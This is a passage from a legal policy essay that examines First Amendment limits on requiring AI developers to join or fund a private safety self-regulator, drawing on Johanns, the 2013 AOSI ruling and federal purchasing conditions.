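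The compute levy in Thomas's July plan would shift part of this problem to cloud companies, because they would pay it directly. Congress could avoid the problem more completely by collecting the levy as a tax and funding the self-regulator from the Treasury, although legislators could then cut the self-regulator's budget whenever they disliked one of its decisions.

*Johanns* supports another defense. If the supervising agency controlled every public statement by the self-regulator, a court might treat the statements as government speech, and developers could not object to funding them. But the self-regulator could then publish a warning about a dangerous model only if the agency approved, so it would lose much of the independence that is supposed to justify using a private body.

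The statute could provide for direct supervision by the agency only as a fallback, which would avoid the cost of letting every developer choose its regulator. If a court ruled that a developer did not have to belong to the self-regulator, the agency would immediately supervise it directly, under the same safety standards and for the same fee. Winning a lawsuit would then end the developer's association with the self-regulator without exempting it from the safety rules. The agency would need the power to hire the self-regulator's testers at short notice, since it could not keep a full team waiting for a case that might never come.

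### Conditions on public money

The government might try to avoid compulsion by making membership a condition of federal contracts or grants. A company can turn down the money, but the First Amendment still limits what the government can require in return.

In 2003 Congress funded organisations that fought HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of them worked with prostitutes and feared that the statement would drive those people away. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the condition by six votes to two. The Court held that Congress could decide which activities to fund, and the law already barred recipients from using the money to promote prostitution. But Congress could not use the funding to make an organisation profess a belief as its own,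 because the organisation could not then contradict that belief when spending its private money.

Conditions on conduct are easier to defend. In 2006 the Supreme Court upheld a law that cut off federal funds to universities whose law schools kept out military recruiters. The schools disagreed with the military's policy on gay service members, but they remained free to say so. Nobody would have mistaken the recruiters' presence for agreement.

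A rule requiring federal agencies to buy only models that have passed an approved safety test should therefore survive a First Amendment challenge, because it defines what the government is buying. A rule requiring suppliers to declare AI an existential danger, or to stop criticising AI regulation, would probably fail. Requiring membership of a self-regulator falls between these. It would be fairly easy to defend if the self-regulator only tested models and checked compliance, and much harder if members had to endorse its policy positions or pay for its lobbying.

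The purchasing rule could avoid the issue by requiring the test result instead of membership. A developer could get the test from the self-regulator or, if it objected to dealing with that body, from CAISI. The government would get the same evidence about the model either way.
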